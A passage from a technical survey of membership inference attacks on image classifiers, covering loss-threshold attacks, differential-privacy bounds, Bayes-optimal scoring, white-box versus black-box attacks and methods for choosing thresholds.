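This is better evidence than the original comparison and more favourable to the average-loss rule, which matched Shokri's attack on MNIST and beat it on both CIFAR datasets. The trained classifiers had the full list of probabilities, but it gave them no useful information beyond the loss. The results also show that much of the attacks' success comes from the accuracy gap alone. On CIFAR-100, the average-loss rule was 33 points above chance and the gap attack was 31. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* suggests that this is because members and non-members often have similar outputs, both among correctly classified images and among misclassified ones. The size of the loss then adds little to knowing whether the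 model was right.

The average-loss rule also needs only one query and one number, the average training loss, whereas Shokri's attack needs many shadow models and the data to train them. Yeom and colleagues note that developers often report this loss when they publish a network. Li and colleagues disagree, saying that it is not normally available and that the natural way to obtain it is to train one or more shadow models and measure their average loss. An attacker who does this needs similar data and knowledge of the training process, as in Shokri's attack, but not a trained attack classifier. Developers testing their own model can compute the average directly.

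### The limit set by differential privacy

Overfitting guarantees an attacker some advantage, and differential privacy limits that advantage to at most *e*^ε − 1. The limit comes from comparing two training runs, one that includes the image in question and one that has a different image in its place. Under differential privacy, the outcome "a model for which the attack answers 'member'" is at most *e*^ε times as likely in the first run as in the second, so on average

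TPR ≤ *e*^ε · FPR

The advantage is therefore at most (*e*^ε − 1) · FPR, which cannot exceed *e*^ε − 1 because the FPR is at most 1. The bound is useful only for ε below ln 2, or about 0.69. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that values this small can make a model less accurate.

The same inequality gives a better bound. It implies that the FPR is at least *e*^(−ε) · TPR, so the advantage is at most 1 − *e*^(−ε), which is always below 1. *That which we call private* (2019) proves this, along with a version for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Humphries and colleagues tightened the bound further by also using the corresponding inequality for the answer "non-member":

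1 − FPR ≤ *e*^ε · (1 − TPR)

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 + advantage ≤ *e*^ε · (1 − advantage), and so

advantage ≤ (*e*^ε − 1) / (*e*^ε + 1)

For ε = 1, this gives 0.46, compared with 0.63 for the bound before it.

All three bounds, like the membership game, assume that every image is drawn independently from the same source. Humphries and colleagues show that the bounds can fail when the training examples are related, for instance because they all come from one hospital. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single example, but many similar examples can together reveal what kind of data the developers used. When Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide the data into members and non-members, some attacks identified every member correctly despite differentially private training. They stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy, which does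 not guarantee that what a group of examples has in common stays hidden.

### Leakage without overfitting

Yeom and colleagues show that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. They describe a malicious trainer, such as a software library or cloud service, that secretly works with the attacker while giving developers a model that seems normal.

1. The trainer and the attacker share several secret keys. The experiments used three.
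2. For each training image, the trainer uses each key to generate an image of what looks like random noise, together with a random-looking label. The same image and key always produce the same result.
3. The trainer adds these noise images and their labels to the training set and trains the network as usual. A large enough network memorises them.
4. To test an image, the attacker uses the keys to generate its three noise images and sends them to the model. If the model predicts all three of the expected labels, the attacker answers "member".

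For a non-member, the model was not trained on the three noise images and can match their labels only by chance. If its predictions were uniformly random, it would match all three once in 1,000 times with ten classes and once in a million with 100.

Yeom and colleagues tried this on the three image datasets. The extra training images lowered the networks' accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. The attacker's advantage was at least 0.98 when the networks were large enough. The attack worked almost equally well on the larger MNIST networks, which had an accuracy gap of less than 2 points, and the larger CIFAR-100 networks, which had a gap of at least 80. The smallest networks leaked less, apparently because they could not store as much extra information.

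These networks do memorise something, but only on noise images that nobody without the keys would think to test. The generalization gap on ordinary images does not reveal this memorisation, and an ordinary loss threshold would probably miss it too, because it uses only the loss on the original image. A poor result for the loss-threshold attack therefore cannot prove that a model is safe, at least if its developers do not trust the software that trained it.

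The 2020 version of the paper adds a case in which nobody is malicious. Some developers train image classifiers to resist small pixel changes designed to cause wrong predictions. This training pushes the boundaries between classes away from the training images, but not necessarily as far from new ones. Yeom and colleagues estimated how much they had to change each image before the model's prediction changed, and used a single shadow model to learn which distances were typical of members. On a set of 1,560 photographs of 12 people's faces, the attack's advantage was around 0.8 in many tests, equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 90%. The attack needs more than black-box access because it uses the network's gradients to find the changes.

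## 2019: the theoretical case for using the loss

In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues gave a theoretical justification for thresholding the cross-entropy loss of image classifiers, which Yeom and colleagues had lacked. They made an assumption about how training produces a model's weights and derived the best possible attack under it. This attack compares the target model's loss on an image with the typical loss of models trained without that image. If the typical loss were the same for every image, the best attack would be the loss-threshold attack.

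### An assumption about trained weights

Training involves chance. Developers usually start from random weights and use the images in random order, so two runs on the same training set end with different weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of ending with a particular set of weights is proportional to

exp(−total training loss / T)

Weights with a lower training loss are therefore more likely, and the "temperature" T determines how much more likely. If one set of weights has a total loss 2 higher than another, it is about 7 times less likely at T = 1 and nearly 500 million times less likely at T = 0.1. As T approaches 0, training always finds the weights with the lowest loss.

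### The derivation

Suppose an attacker has a labelled image *z* and, for now, knows all the other training images. The prior probability that *z* was in the training set is *p*.

1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that z is a member, given the weights, are the prior odds *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of these weights if z is a member, divided by their probability if it is not.
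2. Let R be the total loss on the other training images. If z is not a member, the probability of the weights is exp(−R/T) divided by a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. If z is a member, it is exp(−(R + loss(z))/T) divided by a different constant.
3. In the ratio, R cancels. What remains is exp(−loss(z)/T) divided by the average of the same expression over all the models that training without z might have produced.
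4. Write that average as exp(−τ(z)/T). The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

score = (τ(z) − loss(z)) / T

The probability that z is a member is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*)), where *u* is the score plus ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An attacker who does not know the other training images has to average this probability over the possible sets of those images.

τ(z) is a kind of average loss on z among models trained without z, with low losses counting for more. If T is 1, and half of these models have a loss of 0.2 on z and the other half have a loss of 2.0, the ordinary average is 1.1 but τ(z) is 0.74. Sablayrolles and colleagues describe τ(z) as a measure of the image's difficulty.

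With T = 1 and even prior odds, an easy image with a τ of 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 has a score of 0, so its probability of membership stays at 50%. A hard image with a τ of 3.0 and a loss of 0.5 has a score of 2.5 and a probability of 92%. An attacker who looked only at the loss would think the easy image was more likely to be a member.

The target's weights affect the score only through the loss on z. An attacker who can read the weights therefore gains nothing over one who can only obtain the loss, if both know τ(z). Sablayrolles and colleagues suggest that this may be why they knew of no white-box attack that outperformed the best black-box attacks. But nobody can calculate τ(z) exactly for a neural network, and an attacker normally has to train shadow models to estimate it.

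Differential privacy limits the likelihood ratio in this argument to *e*^ε. Sablayrolles and colleagues deduce that the probability of membership can exceed the prior by at most ε/4. With even prior odds and ε = 0.01, the attacker can be at most 50.25% sure that an image is a member.

### What a constant threshold throws away

Sablayrolles and colleagues simplified the formula into practical attacks. MAST (for "sample threshold") estimates a separate τ(z) for each image. MALT (for "loss threshold") is the loss-threshold attack. It replaces τ(z) with a constant and classifies an image as a member if its loss is below that constant. They argue that Shokri's attack classifiers essentially estimate such a threshold too, but less reliably, because the classifiers must learn it from the class probabilities.

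They illustrate the cost of the constant with a "model" that is only an average. There are 100 random points in 2,000 dimensions, each drawn from a normal distribution with centre μ and a variance of 1 in every dimension. The model θ is the mean of the *n* points that are members, and the loss on a point is half its squared distance from θ. Up to a constant that is the same for all points,

τ(z) = *n* / (2(*n* + 1)) · (squared distance from z to μ)

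A point's difficulty thus depends on how far it lies from the centre of the distribution. Including a point in the training set pulls the mean slightly towards it and lowers its loss, but an atypical member can still have a higher loss than a typical non-member.

If 50 of the points are members, the average loss is about 980 for members and 1,020 for non-members. Within each group, losses have a standard deviation of about 32, mostly because some points lie further from the centre than others, so the best single threshold is right only about 74% of the time. Subtracting the loss from τ(z) removes most of this variation and reduces the standard deviation to about 6, while the difference between the group averages is still 40. A threshold on the result is right more than 99.9% of the time.

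### Results on real images

The gain from MAST almost disappeared on CIFAR-10. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with Shokri's architecture on 15,000 images. For MAST, they trained 30 shadow models on random halves of a pool of 30,000 images, so about 15 models were trained on each image. For each image, they then chose the threshold that best separated its losses under the models trained on it from its losses under the others.

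They compared their results with figures from earlier papers:

| Attack | Figure in the comparison | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "0-1" attack, from Yeom and colleagues | 69.4% | about 78% (calculated) |
| Shadow models, from Shokri and colleagues | 73.9% | about 82% (calculated) |
| MALT | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| MAST | 77.6% | 77.6% |

The comparison labels all four figures as accuracies, but the 69.4% appears to be a precision, as noted earlier, and the 73.9% probably is too, since Shokri and colleagues reported precision and recall on CIFAR-10. Converted to accuracies, both earlier attacks do slightly better than MALT and MAST, although on different networks. The table is therefore no evidence that MALT beats shadow models.

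The comparison between MALT and MAST is sound, and they differ by only half a percentage point. Sablayrolles and colleagues explain that the training images vary so much that τ(z) is hard to estimate well, and that nearly all their estimates were close to one central value, so using them changed few answers. MAST even had a slight advantage, because it set its thresholds on the same images used to test it.

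For ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they used only MALT and the gap attack. They trained two large networks, ResNet-101 and VGG-16, on half of the images. They also varied the data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, in this case mirrored and cropped ones:

| Network | Augmentation | Gap attack | MALT |
|---|---|---|---|
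| ResNet-101 | None | 76.3% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-101 | Mild | 69.5% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-101 | Stronger | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| VGG-16 | None | 77.4% | 90.8% |
| VGG-16 | Mild | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 | Stronger | 63.8% | 64.3% |

Both attacks were tested on the same models, so their results are directly comparable. Without augmentation, using the size of the loss raises attack accuracy by 13 to 14 points over using the accuracy gap alone. With stronger augmentation, the gain is 2.6 points on ResNet-101 and only 0.5 on VGG-16. Developers who want an accurate classifier normally use augmentation, so the 90% figures probably overstate the risk from a typical model.

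Another test used a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, trained to tell trucks from boats in CIFAR-10. With 200 members and 200 non-members, the gap attack was right 52.1% of the time and MALT 54.4%. A third attack, MATT, reached 57.0%. It checks whether the target's weights differ from those of a model trained on other images in the direction that training on z would have moved them.

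MATT uses the weights and beats MALT. This is consistent with the theory, which shows only that an attacker who knows τ(z) does not need the weights, and MALT does not use τ(z). MATT's advantage may come from having a second model to compare the target with. MATT does not work on neural networks, because two networks can make the same predictions with quite different weights.

This test also exposed a weakness in MALT, which was better at identifying non-members than members. When Sablayrolles and colleagues ranked the images by their scores, MALT achieved 55.8% for non-members and 51.9% for members on a measure where 50% is chance. Their explanation is that a high loss is a fairly good sign of a non-member, but both members and non-members can have a low loss.

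### A better estimate of the typical loss

The small gain from MAST left it unclear whether τ(z) was worth estimating. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, returned to the same formula with a simpler estimate. Their attack, BASE, uses the fact that exp(−loss) is the probability a model gives to the true class when the loss is cross-entropy. With T = 1, the attacker can average this probability over the shadow models, and the score becomes

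score = ln(target's probability for the true class / shadow models' average probability for it)

Suppose the target gives the true class a probability of 0.95. If the shadow models give it 0.60 on average, the ratio is 1.58 and the image looks like a member. If they average 0.94, the ratio is 1.01 and the target's confidence provides almost no evidence of membership.

The theoretical formula requires models trained without z, but the main version of BASE trains half of its shadow models on z. Another version uses only models trained without z and multiplies the estimate of τ(z) by a correction factor.

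Lassila and colleagues tested BASE on a Wide ResNet, a modern image network, using 32 shadow models. They compared it with LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack of Carlini and colleagues, which estimates how the losses on each image are distributed when the image is in the training set and when it is not. The area under the ROC curve was 0.629 for BASE and 0.610 for LiRA on CIFAR-10, and 0.748 and 0.727 on CIFAR-100. With only 8 shadow models, the gap on CIFAR-100 was wider, with 0.740 for BASE and 0.692 for LiRA.

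They also proved that BASE ranks images in the same order as one version of RMIA, a recent attack that compares the target image with many others from the same source, but BASE needs far fewer queries. A direct estimate of the 2019 formula can therefore compete with the strongest black-box attacks, and the small gain from MAST is probably due more to its estimates than to the formula. However, these tests did not include MALT, so they do not measure the benefit of τ(z) over a constant.

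Lassila and colleagues also extended the theory to graph networks, where a prediction about one item depends on the items linked to it. Adding an item to the training set can change the loss on its neighbours, and the best attack has to take those changes into account. An ordinary image classifier processes each image separately, so the attack only has to consider the loss on the image itself.

### Whether the weights reveal more than the loss

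BASE keeps the assumption that the probability of the weights depends only on the training loss. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, had already argued that this is false for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The assumption holds for a training method that adds carefully chosen noise at each step and gradually shrinks the steps towards zero. In normal training the steps stay fairly large, and the noise comes from choosing each batch of images at random. This noise moves the weights further in some directions than in others, depending on the curvature of the loss, so two sets of weights with the same training loss need not be equally likely.

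Terms that depend on the weights then no longer cancel in the likelihood ratio. Leaving out regularisation, which has a negligible effect here, Suri and colleagues arrive at the score

loss(z) / (1 + *m*) − (1/*r*) · (‖H⁻¹g‖² / *n* + 2 · (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g))

Here *r* is the learning rate (the size of the training steps), *m* is the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) and *n* is the number of examples. The vector g is the gradient of the loss on z and points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. G is the corresponding gradient for the other training examples, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature. H⁻¹g estimates the size and direction of z's influence on the weights. The attacker needs the weights to calculate g, G or H.

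The loss has a plus sign in this score, so on its own it would make a high loss a sign of membership. Suri and colleagues argue that the other terms normally outweigh it, so the score still falls as the loss rises, but they acknowledge that this part of the argument is not rigorous.

Their theory also makes assumptions that may fail for image classifiers. It requires that training has settled near a minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic and not zero, and that removing one example barely changes the curvature. The result they use for the batch noise also assumes that the loss on each example is close to the average, but the training losses of image classifiers are heavily skewed. The objection to the 2019 assumption is convincing, but the new formula is also an approximation.

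Suri and colleagues used the score as an attack, the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA). They tested it on very small models, using shopping records in 100 classes, MNIST digits sorted into odd and even, and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, followed by the TPR at an FPR of 1%:

| Dataset | Loss threshold | LiRA | IHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.531; 1.0% | 0.644; 4.7% | 0.703; 13.7% |
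| MNIST, odd or even | 0.500; 1.0% | 0.568; 2.8% | 0.542; 2.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.507; 1.0% | 0.578; 3.0% | 0.594; 4.1% |

IHA was clearly best on the shopping records, but on images it did about as well as LiRA, which does not use the weights. Another white-box attack that uses the curvature had the same area under the curve as the loss threshold on all three datasets, so access to the weights does not by itself make an attack better.

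IHA also assumes that the attacker knows every training example except the one in question. To separate the benefit of this knowledge from that of access to the weights, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to a black-box attack that trains 100 models for each record. On a smaller set of shopping records, this attack had an area under the curve of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for IHA. But LiRA reached 0.767 without that knowledge, so access to the weights may help less than the first comparison suggests.

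The attacks also often found different members. At an FPR of about 0.3, IHA and LiRA each identified about 65% of the members in a sample of 500, but gave the same answer for only 44% of them. Two unrelated attacks with these success rates would agree on about 54%. This is some evidence that IHA uses information that the loss does not contain.

IHA needs the extra knowledge, however. When the attacker knew only 90% of the other training records, the area under the curve fell from 0.791 to 0.733. With 20%, it was 0.577, slightly below the 0.589 of a plain loss threshold. IHA also did worse than LiRA on a larger network, where its area was 0.691 and LiRA's was 0.843. Adjusting one of IHA's settings raised its area only to 0.768.

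The Hessian's size is another obstacle, because it has a row and a column for every weight. A network with 10 million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries. An approximation avoids storing the Hessian, but it took 85 seconds per record even on a small network, compared with 0.004 seconds for the loss. Suri and colleagues therefore present IHA as a tool for developers and auditors who have the training data, not as a realistic attack by an outsider. They leave open how much better the best white-box attack is than the best black-box one.

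Researchers still disagree about the answer. Jebreel and colleagues study only black-box attacks, and one reason they cite is the claim that the best attack depends mainly on the loss. *LeakBoost* (2026), however, describes white-box attacks as typically having stronger signals. The question also affects more models than it did in 2019 because developers now publish the full weights of many of them, as *ImpMIA* (2025) points out.

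## 2019 to 2025: how the threshold is chosen

The loss-threshold attack uses one constant in place of each image's difficulty τ(z), but the theory does not say what that constant should be. Yeom's average training loss was the original choice. Researchers have since used several others, which differ in what the attacker must know:

| Threshold | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|
| The target's average training loss | That one number |
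| The value that best separates members from non-members on a shadow model | How the developers trained the target, and similar images |
| A low quantile of the losses on known non-members | Images from the same source that were not in the training set |
| A separate value for each class | The same as for a shadow model, with enough images in every class |
| The value that works best on the target itself | Which images are members |

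The last is available only to an evaluator, such as a developer or researcher who trained the target. Some papers set a threshold on the probability of the true class instead of the loss, which is the same attack. For example, a loss below 0.5 means a probability above *e*^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

### Setting the threshold on a shadow model

Yeom and colleagues had already suggested that an attacker who knows the training algorithm could train their own models to estimate the target's errors. The attacker can also use these models to set the threshold directly.

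1. The attacker trains a shadow model, as in Shokri's attack, and computes its loss on its own training images and on held-out images.
2. The attacker tries each of these losses as a threshold and calculates the TPR and FPR it would give.
3. The attacker keeps the threshold that best serves their aim. For the highest balanced accuracy, this is the one with the largest difference between TPR and FPR.
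4. The attacker applies this threshold, unchanged, to the target's losses.

An attacker who uses a shadow model to choose the threshold needs no attack classifier, since the threshold is the only thing the attacker learns from the shadow model. Applying that threshold to the target model assumes that the two models' losses are on the same scale. If the developers trained the target for longer than the attacker trained the shadow model, for instance, the target's members will probably have lower losses and the threshold will be too high.

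In their comparison of attacks on the same targets, Li and colleagues also tested a threshold tuned for accuracy on shadow models. Overall, it did no better than using the average training loss as the threshold. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-100, stayed the same on MNIST and fell by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, so the best threshold for the shadow models need not be the best for the target.

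There is also a mathematical reason why small errors in the threshold barely reduce the attack's advantage. Raising the threshold flags more members and more non-members. Near the threshold that gives the greatest advantage, it adds almost equal shares of the two groups, so the advantage hardly changes. This does not help if the average training loss is far from the best threshold, as it was in some later experiments.

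### Choosing the false positive rate first

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to missed members and false accusations. An attacker who cares more about false accusations can choose an acceptable FPR and set the threshold to match it. The simplest way is to send the target some images that cannot have been in its training set, such as photographs taken after its release, and sort their losses. If 1% of these images have a loss below 0.02, a threshold of 0.02 gives an FPR of about 1%. The attacker needs no known members or shadow model, but does need enough non-members. With 99 non-members, a threshold equal to their lowest loss has an expected FPR of 1%, and no threshold based on them can reliably achieve a lower one. This method also doesn't measure the TPR.

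Jayaraman and colleagues used a model of the attacker's own to estimate both rates. Their procedure follows the steps above, except that the attacker sets a maximum FPR and chooses the threshold with the highest TPR within that limit. By repeating this for different limits, the attacker can also look for the threshold with the highest advantage or the highest precision. They compared these thresholds with the average training loss on the simple CIFAR-100 network described earlier, which classified only 48% of its training images correctly:

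| Attacker's aim | Threshold | TPR (calculated) | FPR (calculated) | Advantage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of at most 1% | 0.072 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.007 | 65.1% |
| Highest precision | 1.0 | 30% | 11% | 0.190 | 72.7% |
| None (average training loss) | 2.0 | 57% | 24% | 0.330 | 70.3% |
| Highest advantage | 2.9 | 75% | 38% | 0.372 | 66.5% |

The results are averages over five target models, with equal numbers of members and non-members. The two rates follow from the advantage and the precision, since

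FPR = advantage · (1 − precision) / (2 · precision − 1)

The loss threshold transferred well from the attacker's model to the target. An attacker who aimed for an FPR of 1% got 0.8%, and one who expected an FPR of 39% at the point of highest advantage got 38%. Tuning raised the advantage only from 0.33 to 0.37, so the average training loss was again a reasonable choice. The strictest threshold in the table has the lowest precision, because the images with the very lowest losses included many non-members.

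Tuning was far more useful on shopping records. The network fitted its training data perfectly there, with an average training loss of 0.0001. With that average as the threshold, the attack caught 64% of members and wrongly flagged 30% of non-members. Raising the threshold to 0.0006 caught 99% of members and flagged 37% of non-members, which increased the advantage from 0.34 to 0.62. In the image classifiers of Yeom and colleagues, a few large losses had pulled the average above the losses of nearly all members, but whether this happens depends on how skewed the losses are. The average can also vary widely between training runs. On hospital records, it was 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.020, and tuning raised the advantage from 0.51 to 0.63. On news articles, tuning made no clear difference.

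The attack could not reach some low false positive rates (FPRs). Of the 10,000 non-members in the shopping data, 959 on average had a loss of exactly zero, presumably because the computer rounded a probability very close to 1 up to 1. No member can have a loss below zero, so any threshold that flags a member also flags these non-members, and the FPR cannot fall below about 10%. For the news articles, the minimum was about 33%. The CIFAR-100 network was too poorly fitted to have this problem.

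Differentially private training with a very weak guarantee (ε = 100) reduced the number of non-members with zero loss in the shopping dataset to 98, which made a false positive rate of 1% possible. But the noise added in training brought the losses of members and non-members closer together, and the highest precision Jayaraman and colleagues could achieve with a loss threshold fell from 73% to about 60%.

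### A second comparison with Shokri's attack

An attacker can tune Shokri's attack in the same way. Its attack classifiers return a probability of membership, and the original version answers "member" when this exceeds 0.5. Jayaraman and colleagues varied that cut-off and ran the attack, with five shadow models, on the same targets as the loss threshold. On CIFAR-100, the loss threshold did better whether or not they tuned the two attacks:

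| CIFAR-100 | Loss threshold | Shokri's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage, original threshold | 0.330 | 0.260 |
| Precision, original threshold | 70.3% | 62.5% |
| Highest advantage after tuning | 0.372 | 0.269 |
| Highest precision after tuning | 72.7% | 64.9% |

This reverses the result of the original comparison, which used different networks for the two attacks. The newer comparison is therefore fairer, although it used an atypical network that classified only 18% of new images correctly.

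Shokri's attack also transferred poorly on CIFAR-100. When the attacker chose a cut-off for an FPR of 1%, the advantage and precision on the target imply an actual FPR of about 35%. An attacker who relied on the 1% figure would have badly underestimated how many accusations were false. On hospital records, a cut-off chosen for the same 1% rate led to an FPR of about 2%.

Shokri's attack was better on some tabular data. Its highest precision was 89% on hospital records and 92% on news articles, compared with 76% and 58% for the loss threshold. This may be because Shokri's attack trains a separate classifier for each class, whereas the loss-threshold attack uses the same threshold for every class.

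### When members are rare

All these precisions assume equal numbers of members and non-members. The average-loss rule had a precision of 0.694 on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Yeom and colleagues, with a TPR of about 0.99 and therefore an FPR of about 0.44. If only one image in ten is a member,

precision = 0.1 · 0.99 / (0.1 · 0.99 + 0.9 · 0.44) ≈ 0.20

In a pool of 1,000 images with 100 members, the same attack would flag 99 members and about 390 non-members, so about four out of five flagged images would be non-members.

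A different threshold raises precision only if it raises the ratio of TPR to FPR, so the same threshold has the highest precision whether members are common or rare. On CIFAR-100, the best loss threshold that Jayaraman and colleagues found had a precision of 72.7% with equal numbers of members and non-members, a ratio of about 2.7. If only 10% of the examples were members, the same threshold would have a precision of 23%.

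They measured the effect directly where they had enough data. With ten non-members for every member, a prior of about 9%, the highest precision of the loss threshold fell from 73% to 21% on shopping records and from 58% to 12% on news articles, which is hardly better than guessing at random. Shokri's attack fell to 33% and 67% respectively on the same data. CIFAR-100 has too few images for this test, but with two non-members per member, precision had already fallen to 57% for the loss threshold and 55% for Shokri's attack.

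Since no single loss threshold was precise enough, Jayaraman and colleagues added a second measurement. Their Merlin attack makes 100 copies of the input, adds a little random noise to each, and counts how many have a higher loss than the original. Training pushes the loss on members towards a local minimum, so most small changes to a member should increase its loss. A second attack, Morgan, labels an example a member only if it has a high Merlin count and its loss falls between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit excludes examples with an extremely low loss, because these are easy to classify whether or not they were in the training set.

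Morgan's precision was 97.5% on shopping records, even with ten non-members per member, and 100% on CIFAR-100 with two non-members per member. But it reaches this precision by labeling very few records as members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its advantage on CIFAR-100 rounds to 0.0%, which at 100% precision means it identified fewer than five of the 10,000 members. Carlini and colleagues later tried Merlin on more accurate image classifiers and found it did not improve on earlier attacks at low false positive rates, even with carefully chosen noise.

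### A threshold for each class

Song and Mittal proposed a separate threshold for each class, for the same reason that Shokri's attack has a separate classifier for each class. The attacker trains a shadow model as before, but picks the most accurate threshold for each class using the shadow model's members and non-members from that class.

On a network trained on hospital records in 100 classes, this raised the accuracy of a threshold on the true-class probability from 64.7% to 67.8%. The gain was similar for a model trained with a defence against membership inference (55.5% to 58.6%) and for one trained with early stopping (55.8% to 59.4%). Song and Mittal also stress that the attacker should train the shadow model with the same defence as the target. A defence changes the model's probabilities, so thresholds from an undefended shadow model may not fit a defended target.

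They also introduced the modified entropy mentioned earlier, which takes the true label into account. If a model with two classes gives one of them a probability of 0.99, the ordinary entropy is 0.056 whether that class is right or wrong. If *p_y* is the probability of the true class and *p_i* the probability of another class *i*, it is

modified entropy = −(1 − *p_y*) · ln(*p_y*) − Σ *p_i* · ln(1 − *p_i*)

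where the sum runs over all the wrong classes. In the two-class example, it is 0.0002 if the confident prediction is right and 9.1 if it is wrong. As with the loss, a low value suggests a member.

With two classes, modified entropy always ranks images in the same order as the loss. With more classes, it also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.7 on two images, so both have a loss of 0.36. If the other 0.3 goes to a single wrong class on the first image, its modified entropy is 0.21. If it is split evenly between two wrong classes on the second, the modified entropy is 0.16, and the attacker would consider that image more likely to be a member.

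This extra information helped little in practice. Song and Mittal attacked a public CIFAR-100 classifier that correctly classified all its training images and, by their figures, 83% of new ones. With a separate threshold for each class, attack accuracy was 73.7% using the true-class probability and 73.6% using modified entropy. The gap attack, which uses only whether the prediction is correct, reached 58.5%, so the size of the loss revealed much more about membership on this fairly good classifier. Modified entropy helped most on location records, where it raised accuracy from 76.3% to 78.1%.

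Class thresholds mainly help an attacker who wants high precision. When Jayaraman and colleagues added them to the loss threshold attack, its highest advantage barely changed on CIFAR-100, from 0.372 to 0.375, and fell slightly on the other three datasets. But its highest precision rose from 73% to 81% on CIFAR-100, from 76% to 92% on hospital records and from 58% to 93% on news articles. With class thresholds, it was at least as precise as Shokri's attack on all four datasets, which supports the idea that Shokri's attack had been more precise on two of them because it used the class.

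On CIFAR-100, the attacker reached the 81% by identifying about 4.4% of members at an FPR of about 1%, a hundred times the intended 0.01%. The attacker set a separate threshold for each class using 10,000 non-members in total, or about 100 per class. Even a threshold just below the lowest of 100 losses has an expected FPR of about 1%, so splitting the data by class makes very low FPRs harder to guarantee.

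Carlini and colleagues thought class thresholds might help because some classes, such as ImageNet's many dog breeds, are harder than others, but they found less benefit on better classifiers. Class thresholds increased the area under the ROC curve by 2% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but improved neither balanced accuracy nor the true positive rate at low false positive rates. They also tested Song and Mittal's full attack, with modified entropy. Its balanced accuracy was 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and 77.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 59.4% and 78.0% for the plain loss threshold.

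In both sets of results, class thresholds do not improve balanced accuracy on CIFAR images. The results differ on precision, perhaps because Carlini and colleagues looked at false positive rates of 0.1% and below and used a network that classified 60% of new CIFAR-100 images correctly, rather than 18%. Song and Mittal's gain on hospital records may not carry over to CIFAR, because its classes are equal in size. They used class thresholds partly because a model can be more confident about some classes than others when class sizes differ. Correcting for differences between images of the same class requires a threshold for each image, not just each class.

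### Limiting the share of false accusations

The share of flagged examples that are non-members depends on the prior as well as the FPR, so fixing the FPR does not limit it. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that limits the expected value of this share, called the false discovery rate. A false discovery rate of 5% corresponds to an expected precision of 95%, as long as the attacker flags something.

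Their method can be added to an existing attack. For the loss-threshold attack, it would replace the threshold as follows.

1. The attacker sets aside *n* images that are known to be non-members and computes their losses.
2. For each image under test, the attacker counts how many of the known non-members have a loss no higher than its own, and calculates

   *p* = (1 + count) / (*n* + 1)

A small *p* means that few non-members have so low a loss. The attacker sorts the *T* images under test from the smallest *p* to the largest, and multiplies each *p* by *T* divided by its position in the order. If an image further down the order has a smaller product, the attacker uses that product instead. The attacker then flags every image whose adjusted value is at most α, the chosen limit on the false discovery rate.

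Suppose five images have *p* values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.045, 0.20 and 0.60, and α is 0.05. The adjusted values are 0.005, 0.030, 0.075, 0.25 and 0.60, so the attacker flags two images. Without the adjustment, the attacker would flag the third as well. The effective loss threshold depends on the whole batch, becoming more lenient when many images have unusually low losses and stricter when hardly any do.

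Zhao and colleagues state two guarantees. The probability that a non-member has an unadjusted *p* of α or less is at most α, which limits the FPR. After the adjustment, the false discovery rate is at most α multiplied by the share of non-members in the batch. That share cannot exceed 1, so the attacker knows the rate is at most α without knowing the share. Both guarantees are averages over many repetitions, so the share of false accusations in any one batch can be higher.

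The method assumes that the known non-members and the non-members under test are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Images drawn at random from one source satisfy this. If the known non-members come from a different hospital than the images under test, their losses may be systematically higher or lower, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail, the scores of the known non-members also come from shadow models, while the scores of the images under test come from the target. The guarantee then requires the shadow models to behave like the target on non-members. An attacker could avoid this requirement by sending the known non-members to the target.

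In experiments on image classifiers, the measured false discovery rate was mostly within α. When the method was combined with LiRA on CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of members and non-members and α = 0.15, the rate was 0.145. This is below α but nearly twice 0.075, the tighter limit that the theorem gives when half the images are non-members, so the theorem's assumptions seem to have held only approximately. In the main tests of the limit, half or three quarters of the images were members. These tests therefore do not show how well the method works when members are rare, which is when an attacker needs it most.

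The attacker may also find no members, even with the guarantee. In the shopping records used by Jayaraman and colleagues, about 10% of non-members had zero loss, so no record could have a *p* much below 0.1. With α = 0.05, the attacker would flag no records. This keeps the false discovery rate at zero and is the right result when an attack cannot tell its most suspicious records apart.

### Thresholds chosen by the evaluator, and what papers should report

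Many published results use thresholds that an attacker could not have chosen. Carlini and colleagues computed the full ROC curve for each attack from the target's known members and non-members, then read off the highest TPR at a given FPR. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, because it measures how well each attack's scores separate the two groups without the effect of a badly chosen threshold. It also suits a developer who wants a cautious estimate of how much a model leaks. But it assumes the ideal threshold, and an actual attacker will usually do somewhat worse.

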